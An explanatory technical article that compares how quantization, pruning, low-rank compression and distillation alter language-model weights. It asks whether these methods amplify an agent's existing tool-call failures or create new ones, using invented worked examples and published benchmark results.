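# Do pruning, low-rank compression and distillation damage language models the same way quantization does?

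## What do the four compression methods change in a model?

A large language model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and a program that multiplies them in a set order. Its billions of weights make it expensive to store and run. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, started from a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that took up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. Compression means making such a model smaller or cheaper while trying to keep its behaviour the same. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Pruning removes weights, low-rank compression replaces a matrix of weights with the product of two thinner matrices, and distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of the large one.

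### From weights to tokens, and from tokens to agents

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the work inside a layer is multiplication of a vector by a weight matrix, $y = Wx$. After the last layer, one more matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

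$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the highest logit dominates. At $T=1$, logits of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 become probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. The program then picks a token, either by drawing from these probabilities or by always taking the most likely one ("greedy" decoding), adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. A change in the weights therefore affects the text only by changing the logits. Under greedy decoding, the text stays the same until another token overtakes the top one, which in this example takes a relative shift of 0.5 in the logits.

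Perplexity, the oldest measure for compressed models, comes from the same probabilities. It is $e$ raised to the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next in real text. A perplexity of 5.68 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five or six tokens. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, a few changed decisions barely affect it. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, use the same average without the exponential and compute it separately for mathematics, code and question answering.

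A single-turn test gives the model one prompt and grades one answer, so the model has no chance to recover from a mistake. An agent is a model running in a loop. It can write a tool call, which is a function name and arguments in a fixed format. The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result or an error message to the text, and the model continues. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an agent benchmark called τ²-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for a shop or a telephone company while another model plays the customer. Half of the telephone episodes take about 16 agent turns or more, which gives the agent many chances to make mistakes and to recover from them. For example, if it calls a tool that does not exist, the environment returns an error and the agent can try something else. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong,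 Tang and colleagues (2025) complained that evaluations of compressed models had been almost entirely single-turn.

### Quantization: rounding to a shared grid

One small invented matrix will serve for all four methods:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.92 & 0.22 \\ -1.60 & -0.92 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of a weight matrix $W$ computes one output, and each column multiplies one input. $\hat W$ is the compressed matrix, and $\Delta W = \hat W - W$ is the weight error.

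The simplest quantizer is round-to-nearest. A group of weights shares one step size $s$, and every weight moves to the closest multiple of it:

$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. With $N=4$ and a largest weight of 1.60, the step is $1.60/8 = 0.2$. Dividing $W$ by 0.2 gives 4.6, 1.1, −8 and −4.6, which round to 5, 1, −8 and −5. Those four integers and the one step size are all that needs storing. Multiplied back out, they give

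$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & 0.20 \\ -1.60 & -1.00 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & -0.02 \\ 0 & -0.08 \end{pmatrix}$$

No error can exceed half a step. Kurt gives the standard approximation, in which the errors are uniform between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, with mean zero and variance $s^2/12$. Each extra bit cuts that variance by a factor of about four. For the four weights in the example, the formula predicts a total squared error of 0.0133. The actual total is 0.0132, but such close agreement is luck with so few weights. The step depends on the largest weight in the group, so a single outlier makes the grid coarser for all the other weights. This is why practical formats use small groups, often of 32 or 128 weights.

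GGUF is a file format that stores a model's metadata and weights in a single file and supports many quantized data types, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF* page. People mostly use it with llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) is a quantization algorithm that tries to preserve each layer's output rather than its weights. It looks for the quantized weights $\hat W$ that minimise $\|WX - \hat WX\|^2$ on sample inputs $X$. It rounds one column at a time and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. Its weight error therefore includes these deliberate adjustments as well as rounding noise.

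The 4-bit agents of Jang and colleagues use AWQ, which protects the weights that multiply the largest inputs. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to 3 bits, and perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of columns with the largest inputs at 16 bits brought it back to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights brought it only to 22.37. Mixed precision is awkward to run on hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important columns by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. This scaling leaves the product unchanged but reduces the relative rounding error on those columns.

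### Pruning: setting weights to zero

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the shape of the matrix alone. Magnitude pruning zeroes the smallest ones. Removing half the weights of $W$, one from each row, takes out 0.22 and the −0.92 in the bottom row:

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.92 & 0 \\ -1.60 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second input now has no influence on anything. That might be fine if the second input is always tiny, and magnitude pruning has no way to tell. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, point out that in large language models a few inputs run about 100 times larger than typical ones, so a small weight on a huge input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input over a small set of sample texts,

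$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

and removes the lowest scores within each row. Suppose the first input has norm 1 and the second has norm 2. The top row scores 0.92 and 0.44, so 0.22 goes, as before. The bottom row scores 1.60 and 1.84, so now the −1.60 goes, the largest weight in the matrix. The squared weight error comes out nearly three times that of magnitude pruning (2.61 against 0.89), and yet the squared error in the layer's output is about a quarter smaller (2.75 against 3.58).

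The same trade helps in real models. When Sun and colleagues set half of LLaMA-7B's weights to zero, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning and to 54.2% with Wanda.

Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens) or layers. Removing the neuron whose output is computed by the bottom row of $W$ deletes that row, along with the column of the next matrix that multiplied the neuron's output. Both matrices get smaller, so ordinary hardware can run them faster. Scattered zeros often bring no speed-up without special hardware support.

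### Low-rank compression: keeping the largest directions

Any matrix factors as $W = U\Sigma V^T$, its singular value decomposition (SVD). $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one, and $\Sigma$ holds non-negative numbers, the singular values, in falling order. In other words, $W$ is a sum of simple one-column-times-one-row matrices, each with a singular value as its strength. Truncated SVD keeps the $k$ strongest and drops the rest. The example has singular values 2.06 and 0.24, and keeping only the stronger gives

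$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.824 & 0.412 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.824 & 0.412 \\ -1.648 & -0.824 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared weight error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, here $0.24^2 = 0.058$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix of the same rank has a smaller error. This saves no storage for a 2×2 matrix, but a 4096×4096 matrix cut to rank 1024 can be stored with half as many numbers.

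That guarantee covers only error in the weights, and the inputs multiply some weight errors far more than others. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, used plain truncated SVD to remove 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 20,061, leaving the model unusable. Their own method rescales each matrix according to its inputs before truncating it, which minimises the output error for the given rank, and at the same 20% perplexity is 7.94. Later methods improve on SVD-LLM. *Dobi-SVD* (2025), for example, learns where to truncate each layer and reports a perplexity of 9.07 on the same model at 40% compression, compared with 13.11 for SVD-LLM.

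### Distillation: matching the outputs

Distillation ignores the large model's weights and works from its outputs. The large model (the teacher) assigns probabilities to the next token throughout a body of text, and a training run adjusts a smaller model (the student) until its probabilities come close. In the words of von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, the aim is to minimise a divergence between the two output distributions or between internal representations, often on text that the teacher generated. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over positions $t$ and vocabulary tokens $v$:

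$$L = \sum_t \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{student}}(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

Let $W$ be the last matrix of a teacher with a two-token vocabulary. For the input (1, −1), the teacher's logits are 0.70 and −0.68, which give probabilities of 80% and 20%. A student that gives 73% and 27% has a loss of about 0.012. The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

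But agreement on probabilities does not require agreement on weights. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the student

$$W_{\text{student}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.52 & 1.14 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has half as many non-zero weights as the teacher and reproduces its probabilities on every possible input. Subtract one matrix from the other anyway and the squared difference is 6.81, far more than any pruning error above. As a measure of damage that number is meaningless. Usually one cannot even do the subtraction, because the student has fewer layers or narrower ones and its weights have no counterparts in the teacher.

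"Distillation damage" means different things depending on how the student is trained. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so many teams prune the teacher first and then distil, which means the student starts with the teacher's surviving weights. NVIDIA's Minitron models are the best-known example, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the same recipe to a Polish model. Cheng and colleagues also use the term distillation, but they train an existing small model further on text from a teacher and measure the change against that small model's own starting point.

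### The weight errors side by side

The table lists the errors for the example matrix, with a semicolon separating the rows of $\Delta W$. The output error assumes uncorrelated inputs with the norms from the Wanda example (1 and 2). The comparison is not fair because the methods save different amounts of memory.

| Method | $\Delta W$ | Squared weight error | Squared output error |
|---|---|---|---|
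| 4-bit rounding | 0.08, −0.02; 0, −0.08 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| Magnitude pruning, half the weights | 0, −0.22; 0, 0.92 | 0.89 | 3.58 |
| Wanda, half the weights | 0, −0.22; 1.60, 0 | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Truncated SVD, rank 1 | −0.096, 0.192; −0.048, 0.096 | 0.058 | 0.196 |
| SVD after rescaling for the inputs, rank 1 | −0.252, 0.123; −0.099, 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.143 |

Rounding spreads a small error over nearly all the weights. Pruning leaves the kept weights unchanged, but each removed weight is off by its full value. The SVD error also affects every weight, but it consists of the singular components that truncation discards, so its entries are not independent. In the example, one row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of the other, so an input that causes an error in one output causes an error in both.

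Removing a layer fits this scheme badly and is more naturally described as a change to the computation. Layers in these models add their result to a running vector, so a missing layer could be described as one whose weights are all zero. But that error is as large as the weights themselves, and every later layer then receives inputs unlike those it had in training.

Retraining further complicates the comparison, because $\Delta W$ then combines the damage from compression with what the model learned from the new data. Quantization to 4 bits usually involves no retraining, which is much of its appeal. Frantar and colleagues processed a model of 175 billion weights in about four GPU hours. Quantization-aware training exists, and *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that developers can train for a given llama.cpp format, but Lin and colleagues consider it hard to scale to large models. Wanda needs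 no retraining either. SVD-LLM uses a formula to recompute part of the compressed weights at compression of 40% and above, and can add a short training run. Training is common after structured pruning, either as a brief run ("healing") or as full distillation, as in Minitron, and distillation is itself training.

### The question

Jang and colleagues found that with 4-bit weights, the worst-hit model repeated its existing tool-call errors about 2.5 times as often but made almost no new ones, while its benchmark score stayed flat. They attribute this to small disturbances in the logits that average about zero and tip nearly tied decisions. Because this explanation does not depend on rounding, they conjectured that pruning, low-rank compression and the drift from distillation should also amplify old failures and not create new ones, but they did not test this. Whether they are right depends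 on whether the disturbance to the logits is still small and still averages about zero when it comes from a deleted weight, a truncated spectrum, a missing layer or a student that never had the teacher's weights.

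## How can an amplified failure be told from a new one?

The conjecture is about which errors a compressed model makes, but an accuracy score only counts errors. Separating old failures from new ones therefore requires comparing the individual errors before and after compression. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined public records of 1,707 cases in which an original and a compressed model had run on the same benchmark task. The two accuracies were identical in 145 cases, but in 128 of them the models got different questions right.

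### Five measures on one invented example

Suppose a customer-service agent attempts the same 500 tasks once with its original weights and once with each of two compressed versions, A and B. The agent can recover from many of its errors, so errors and failed tasks are counted separately.

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a tool only the customer has | 60 | 110 | 55 |
| Wrong order number | 30 | 74 | 35 |
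| Badly formatted date | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Refund to the wrong account | 0 | 4 | 70 |
| Invented discount code | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **All errors** | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| **Tasks solved** | 400 | 390 | 390 |
| Solved by the original, now failed | – | 40 | 25 |
| Failed by the original, now solved | – | 30 | 15 |

Let $n_e$ be the number of times error $e$ occurs in the original model's logs, and $n'_e$ the number in the compressed model's. The failure set $F$ contains every error with $n_e > 0$, here the top three rows. Two ratios follow directly:

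$$\text{volume multiplier} = \frac{\sum_e n'_e}{\sum_e n_e}, \qquad \text{new share} = \frac{\sum_{e \notin F} n'_e}{\sum_e n'_e}$$

The frequency correlation shows whether common errors stay common and rare ones stay rare. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of counts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_e (n_e - \bar n)(n'_e - \bar n')}{\sqrt{\sum_e (n_e - \bar n)^2 \, \sum_e (n'_e - \bar n')^2}}$$

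It equals 1 if compression multiplies every count by the same factor. The flip rate depends only on the final outcomes, not on the errors. If $b$ of $N$ tasks go from solved to failed and $c$ go from failed to solved, the flip rate is $(b+c)/N$.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Volume multiplier | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Volume multiplier, old errors only | 1.96 | 1.00 |
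| New share | 2% | 50% |
| Frequency correlation | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Flip rate | 14% | 8% |

Model A amplifies existing failures, while model B produces new ones. Both have the same accuracy and overall multiplier, and B has a lower flip rate despite its new failures. The correlation distinguishes the two models only if it is computed over all five errors. Over the three old errors alone, it is 0.96 for A and 0.98 for B, which would make B look like the purer case of amplification.

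The multiplier can be calculated from total errors or from errors per tool call. Jang and colleagues report a 2.5-fold increase in total errors, but the 4-bit agent also made more calls, so its errors per call increased 2.0-fold.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues introduced flips as a measure for compressed models, but left out changes from one wrong answer to another. Those changes matter here because a model that gives a different wrong answer may have acquired a new error. Blagojevich and Sunderland count them in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026). A 4-bit version of Clef, a 27-billion-weight model that picks one option from a fixed list, changed 1,000 of 31,275 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy fell by six questions.

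*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for a real loss of accuracy with McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. If compression did no net harm, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. By chance alone, invented model A would then have at least 40 losses in its 70 flips about 14% of the time, and invented model B would have at least 25 in its 40 about 8% of the time. Both figures are above the customary 5% threshold, so the test doesn't show that either model lost accuracy. But Singh stresses that such a result doesn't prove accuracy stayed the same. When two equally accurate models disagree on 12% of questions, the typical rate he found, a test needs 1,855 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that their accuracy is within two points.

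### New to the question or new to the model

Counting failed tasks instead of error types reverses the conclusion in the example. The original model solved 40 of the 110 tasks that model A fails, so 36% of model A's failures are new. For model B, the figure is 25 of 110, or 23%. Both counts are correct, because model A makes an error the original also made, calling the customer's tools, but makes it in tasks where the original did not.

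Studies of real models differ in the same way. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) counts a stereotyped answer as new if the original model never gave one to that question, even if it gave many to others. By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sorts the failures of coding agents into a handful of end results, such as a wrong answer or a program that runs out of time. An uncompressed model probably produces most of these already, so usually only their frequencies can change. With AWQ quantization, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's wrong answers fell from 65.0 to 59.7 per run, while its invalid returns rose from 21.7 to 29.0. The categories are too broad to show whether the extra invalid returns involve a mistake the model had never made before.

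Even with fixed categories, a failure's label can depend on the order in which the sorting rules are applied. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) divides the failures of Polish tool-using models into protocol errors, arithmetic errors and fixation on one tool, but some failures fit more than one category. With the rule order used in the study, 130 of 140 failures by a model called PLLuM count as arithmetic errors.

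Jang and colleagues' explanation predicts that a compressed model will fail on some questions the original answered correctly, where the original only narrowly favored the right answer. It does not predict that a new type of error will become common. Evidence against their conjecture therefore has to come from the types of error, or from failures on questions the original model answered correctly by a wide margin.

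### How often must a model succeed before a failure is new?

If an error has a true rate $p$, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still compatible with never having seen the error (a one-sided 95% bound):

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of $n$ independent draws shows a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45% for 5 draws, 14% for 20, 3% for 100, and roughly $3/n$ for larger samples. Rath and Maliakkal drew five answers per question and treated a question as unbiased if none was stereotyped.

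Suppose a model gives a bad answer to each of 1,000 questions 10% of the time. After five draws per question, about 590 questions will have no bad answers. In five more draws from the same model, about 242 of those 590 will have at least one. Someone comparing the two sets carelessly would report new failures on 41% of the clean questions, even though the model was not compressed between them.

The 45% limit applies to a single question. If 95% of the questions in a test come out clean, they cannot all have failure rates near 45%, since a rate of 45% on every question would leave only 5% clean. A second set of draws from the original model measures the false alarms directly.

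Under greedy decoding, repeated runs add almost no information, and a correct answer that barely ranks first looks as safe as one that leads by a lot. Only the margin between the top two tokens would show the difference.

For error types in agent logs, the number of tasks is a better sample size than the number of errors, because an agent that gets stuck can make the same invalid call ten times in a row, which is one failure. In the invented example, no wrong refunds in 500 tasks means the original model makes this error in at most 0.6% of tasks, or about three in 500. If model B's 70 wrong refunds are spread over many tasks, they are clearly new. Model A's four could easily be a rare error that the original model also makes.

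Amplification alone can make rare errors appear for the first time. An error that the original model makes on average once every two runs of the benchmark has a 61% chance of not appearing in any one run. If compression doubles that rate, the error has a 63% chance of appearing. A compressed model that only doubles every error rate will therefore show a few errors missing from the original's logs. For this reason, a new failure has to mean one that was absent *or negligibly rare* before, and a handful of unfamiliar errors does not refute the conjecture.

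### When only a few errors are possible

The tool-name errors that Jang and colleagues counted involved only 24 distinct names, 23 of which were real tools on the customer's side of the benchmark. With so few names, a low share of new errors is less impressive than it sounds.

Suppose 22 errors are possible and the original model has already made 20 of them. A compressed model that picked its errors at random from the 22 would still have a new share of only 9%, so the new share is informative only when compared with this chance level. A multiple-choice question with four options allows only three errors and a yes-or-no question only one, while free text has no such limit.

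The frequency correlation is more reliable here, since random picking would reduce it to about zero. But if one error makes up most of the count both before and after, $r$ is high whatever happens to the rest. A rank correlation is a useful check because it compares the order of the errors, not their counts.

### The original model also disagrees with itself

Two runs of the same model can differ even under greedy decoding. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which a server adds numbers slightly changes the logits, and that order can depend on which other requests it is handling. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same command, and 1.31% of its scored answers flipped. Different hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. With 4-bit weights, 12.6% of answers flipped, well above the variation in the unchanged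 model.

Noise can be as large as the effect of gentler compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two models on the same 2,400 decisions. Restarting the server program vLLM changed up to 22 decisions, depending on the model and the number format. Quantizing to 8 bits in llama.cpp changed 21 decisions in one model and 25 in the other. Those 8-bit changes are real, because restarting llama.cpp changed none. The noise therefore has to be measured in the same software as the comparison. One repeat may not be enough to measure it, since three starts of the same 4-bit build of Clef, compared in pairs, differed by 4, 22 and 22 decisions.

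For agents, an evaluator can also treat the second run of the original model as if it were a compressed model and compute all the measures again. If that run contains 100 errors, two of them wrong refunds, its new share is 2%, the same as model A's and far below model B's 50%.

### Distillation has no single "before"

Quantization, pruning and low-rank compression each start from one model, so the failures in that model's logs are the baseline for the compressed version. A distilled student could be compared with its teacher, with itself before distillation, or with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

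Suppose a distilled student misreads dates 12% of the time. That is six times its teacher's rate of 2%, but less than half the student's own rate of 30% before distillation. A same-size model trained on the same text without a teacher also misreads dates 12% of the time, so there is no sign that the teacher affected the error rate.

The right comparison for a distilled student depends on the question. A company replacing the teacher with the student cares which errors the teacher already made. Comparing the student with its own starting point shows what training changed, but this is useful only if the student was already a working model. A student that starts from random weights fails at everything, so none of its later failures could count as new. For a student made by pruning the teacher, as in Minitron, the starting point is the pruned model before retraining. Only a comparison with a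 same-size model trained without a teacher can separate the effect of distillation from the effect of being small.

Published comparisons often include only the teacher. Kübler and colleagues compare a pruned and distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B with its parent and find that 21% of the scored answers flip and accuracy drops by 2.6 points. Without the other two models, we can't tell how much of this comes from pruning and how much from the training afterwards. Jang and colleagues include "distillation drift" in their conjecture without specifying what the student drifts from. They probably mean the teacher, since they compare this drift with other changes to a given model.

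### What would count as evidence

A convincing case for amplification needs error counts by type from both the original and compressed models. The old errors have to increase by more than they do in a repeat run, and the correlation between the two models' counts has to include any new errors. A low share of new errors supports the case only if it is well below the share expected by chance for that list of errors.

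To show convincingly that failures are new, a study needs an error type whose rate after compression is clearly above the highest rate consistent with the original model's sample. If the study compares results on individual questions, it needs many draws per question, a fresh set of draws from the original, or margins showing that the original was not close to failing. A distillation study also has to name the reference model against which it counts a failure as new.

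Accuracy and flip rates measure how much a method has changed a model, but they alone can't distinguish amplified failures from new ones. A method can also cause both, for example by doubling the old errors and adding others. In that case, readers need both the multiplier for the old errors and the share of errors that are new.

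## Does quantization only amplify failures the model already has?

Jang and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and customer-service domain. At 4 bits, quantization clearly amplified an existing failure in one combination and changed the other nine little or not at all. At 2 bits, other models fail in ways that amplification can't explain.

### Ten cells and two kinds of error

In τ²-bench's retail domain, only the agent can act on the shop's records. In its telecom domain, the simulated customer also has tools for things people do on their own phones, such as switching off airplane mode or running a speed test. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the telecom agent 13 tools and the customer 30. The agent can ask the customer to use these 30 tools but can't call them itself.

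Jang and colleagues tested four models in both domains, a dense and a mixture-of-experts (MoE) version each of Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.6. A dense model uses all of its weights for each token, while an MoE model uses only some. They also tested two older Qwen-3.5 models in telecom only, for a total of ten model-domain pairs, or cells. Each cell had three arms, with the agent's weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and each arm had 456 episodes, four for each of 114 tasks. The same 16-bit Qwen model played the customer throughout, so only the agent's precision changed between arms.

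The researchers counted two kinds of failed call: calls to a tool the agent does not have, and calls that use a real tool but name a record the database does not contain, such as a wrong order number. Retail had none of the first kind, and telecom had almost none of the second. The table gives the main kind in each domain as a percentage of the agent's calls. Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant.

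| Domain | Model | 16-bit | 4-bit | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Gemma-4-31B | 1.78 | 2.19 | +0.41 |
| Retail | Gemma-4-26B (MoE) | 4.18 | 5.65 | +1.48 |
| Retail | Qwen-3.6-27B | 1.70 | 1.58 | −0.13 |
| Retail | Qwen-3.6-35B (MoE) | 1.75 | 1.69 | −0.06 |
| Telecom | Gemma-4-31B | 19.51 | 38.26 | **+18.75** |
| Telecom | Gemma-4-26B (MoE) | 19.26 | 23.05 | +3.79 |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.38 | 0.47 | +0.09 |
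| Telecom | Qwen-3.6-35B (MoE) | 0.04 | 0.26 | +0.23 |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.26 | 1.21 | **+0.95** |
| Telecom | Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.61 | 0.43 | −0.18 |

### The same wrong tools, more often

With 16-bit weights, Gemma-4-31B called tools that weren't on its list 649 times in 3,326 calls. With 4-bit weights, it did so 1,646 times in 4,302 calls. The count at 8 bits was 554, a little lower than at 16 bits, so the whole increase came between 8 and 4 bits.

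The 4-bit agent called nearly the same wrong tools as the 16-bit agent. Only 3 of the 1,646 calls named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never tried. The correlation between the 16-bit and 4-bit counts was 0.97 by frequency and above 0.94 by rank. The multiplier varied by tool. Calls to `can_send_mms`, which checks whether the phone can send picture messages, rose from 148 to 484, and calls to `check_network_status` rose from 142 to 314.

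In the errors that Jang and colleagues call tool-name hallucinations, every name except one near-miss belongs to a real tool on the customer's phone. The agent tried to run the check itself instead of asking the customer to run it. In one 4-bit episode, it called `can_send_mms` four times and got an error each time. A few turns later, it correctly told the customer which tool to use to change the phone's network setting.

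The increase was much the same in every task, about 17.6 points, whether the 16-bit agent had made many such calls there or few. At that rate a task that began at 5% would end near 23%, and one that began at 40% would end near 58%. So the confusion also spread to tasks in which the original agent had mostly avoided it. Many of the extra failures are new to the task, though not to the model. (The 16-bit rates rest on four episodes per task, and noise in them makes a proportional increase look flatter than it is. The true pattern may lie somewhere between the two.)

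### Where nothing was amplified

Qwen-3.6-27B made only nine calls to missing tools in its 456 telecom episodes at 16 bits, and its rate barely changed at 4 bits. Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization does large damage only where a model already fails regularly, because it tips decisions that were already close. They add that regular failure is not enough for large damage, and the evidence for this second claim is strong. In the Gemma-4 MoE model's telecom runs, 19.3% of calls were to missing tools, almost exactly the dense model's rate. At 4 bits, the number of these calls rose from 841 to about 882, a factor of 1.05, with some missing tools called more often and others less.

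There is weaker evidence that quantization causes a large rise only when the model already has the failure. Eight cells started below 5%, and none rose by more than 1.5 points. Even if the eight were independent, up to 31% of such cells could still have a large rise (a one-sided 95% bound), and they are not independent, since several share a model. Both cells with a high starting rate are also Gemma models in telecom, so the model family could matter rather than the starting rate.

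Among models with low failure rates before quantization, the starting rate predicts little about how much quantization will raise it. Qwen-3.5-27B's rate rose from 0.26% to 1.21%, a larger proportional increase than Gemma's, while the smaller Qwen-3.5 model started higher, at 0.61%, and did not rise.

### How much the counts can prove

The possible wrong tools were essentially the customer's 30, but that small number doesn't explain the low share of new errors. The 4-bit agent used 22 of the 30, and the 16-bit agent had already tried at least 19 of those. An agent that picked at random from all 30 would have made roughly 30% new calls, compared with the observed 0.18%.

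The count misses errors that produce no "tool not found" message, such as a wrong diagnosis, bad advice to the customer or a permitted tool used at the wrong moment. If quantization had added many harmful errors of this sort, the score would probably have dropped further than it did, from 66.7% to 65.4%, although the score can miss errors too. The retail results are somewhat reassuring, because no model wrote the name of a nonexistent tool at 16 or 4 bits, even though nothing prevented it.

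Repetition is a more serious problem. In one of the printed 4-bit episodes, the agent calls `check_sim_status` ten times in a row until the benchmark ends the episode, and all ten errors count toward the total. At 4 bits, 46 episodes ended by reaching the error limit, compared with 5 at 16 bits. Excluding those episodes, at about ten errors each, leaves roughly 1,190 errors at 4 bits and 600 at 16 bits, which is still about double. Episodes with five or more failed calls also rose from 51 to 173, so a few stuck episodes can't account for the increase.

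But the totals don't separate new mistakes from repeated ones. If 4-bit weights mainly make the agent worse at abandoning a failed call, the logs would contain more bad calls with the same names because the agent keeps repeating them, and the damage would be in the repetition rather than the choice of tool. Counting only the first call to each wrong tool in each episode would distinguish the two. Jang and colleagues plan to release the logs, so anyone could then do this.

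The correlation and the three new names come from a single cell. The two families also had different 4-bit recipes, with Gemma's weights sharing a step size in groups of 32 and Qwen's in groups of 128. The recipe is an unlikely explanation because the smaller groups should have favoured Gemma, and the Gemma MoE model also had groups of 32 but showed no clear rise. However, nobody has requantized both families the same way to rule it out.

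Quantization can also make existing errors rarer. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on twenty order-handling tasks under five prompts. One tool call failed temporarily in each episode. On tasks that both versions of Qwen2.5-7B could complete without the fault, the 8-bit version's recovery rate was 50 points lower than the 4-bit version's under one prompt and 35 points higher under another. This is a reason not to generalise from one benchmark with one prompt.

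Hu's other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, often submitted an unevaluated expression such as 200.0 * 0.5 when the instructions asked for a number. Under one prompt, 30 of the 38 successful 8-bit episodes contained this error, compared with 3 of the 20 successful 4-bit episodes. The two versions succeeded at different sets of tasks, and Hu did not test a 16-bit version. Still, an error the model already made was much less common with stronger quantization.

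### Lost facts at 4 bits, lost computation at 2

How far the amplification pattern could extend to lower bit widths depends on what quantization does inside the model. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving Llama-3.1-8B openings such as "The capital of [X] is" and checking the next token. It tested weights at 16, 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, using mainly GPTQ for quantization. The 16-bit model got 7,777 facts right, and the 4-bit model got 2,116 (27%) of those wrong. Three other models of similar size lost about 12% each.

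The researchers then looked at how the model fails on the lost facts, and found two different conditions. In *signal degradation* the model still does the right computation, but less precisely. In *computation collapse* parts of the model stop working and the information disappears in the early layers. They used several tests:

- They ranked the correct answer among all tokens in the vocabulary.
- They applied the model's final matrix to the vector after each layer, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. (This technique is called the logit lens.)
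- They copied vectors from the 16-bit model into the quantized one, one position at a time, to see whether the right answer returned.
- They compared the gates in each layer, which are numbers whose sign largely decides whether a neuron is active.
- They measured how far the error in the layer's vectors lies along the directions that carry most of the original signal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | 4 bits | 2 bits |
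|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct answer | Usually still near the top, for example in the top five | In the thousands |
| Correct answer in the middle and late layers | Appears, but weaker than in the original | Never appears |
| Original vector restored at the end of the subject's name | Often recovers the answer | Has no effect |
| Gates with the wrong sign | Few | Over 30% |
| Overlap of error and signal | About 0.3 | About 0.8 |

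The 4-bit column fits the idea that compression changes answers when the top candidates were already close, since another answer overtakes the correct one, which stays near the top. Results from a second quantizer, AWQ at 4 bits, also support this. It got 28% of the 2,116 lost facts right, so some of the losses depend on the particular rounding errors, but most of these facts are vulnerable to either method.

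The results in the 2-bit column don't fit the idea that quantization only amplifies existing failures. When the correct answer has fallen to rank 5,000, the model has not just narrowly preferred another answer, and it outputs common tokens such as "the" or a full stop instead. Quantizing a few layers is enough to cause this kind of damage. When Zhou and colleagues set only the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits and left the rest at 16, accuracy on the facts the model still got right after 4-bit quantization fell from 100% to 42%. With the first six layers at 2 bits, it was 2.5%.

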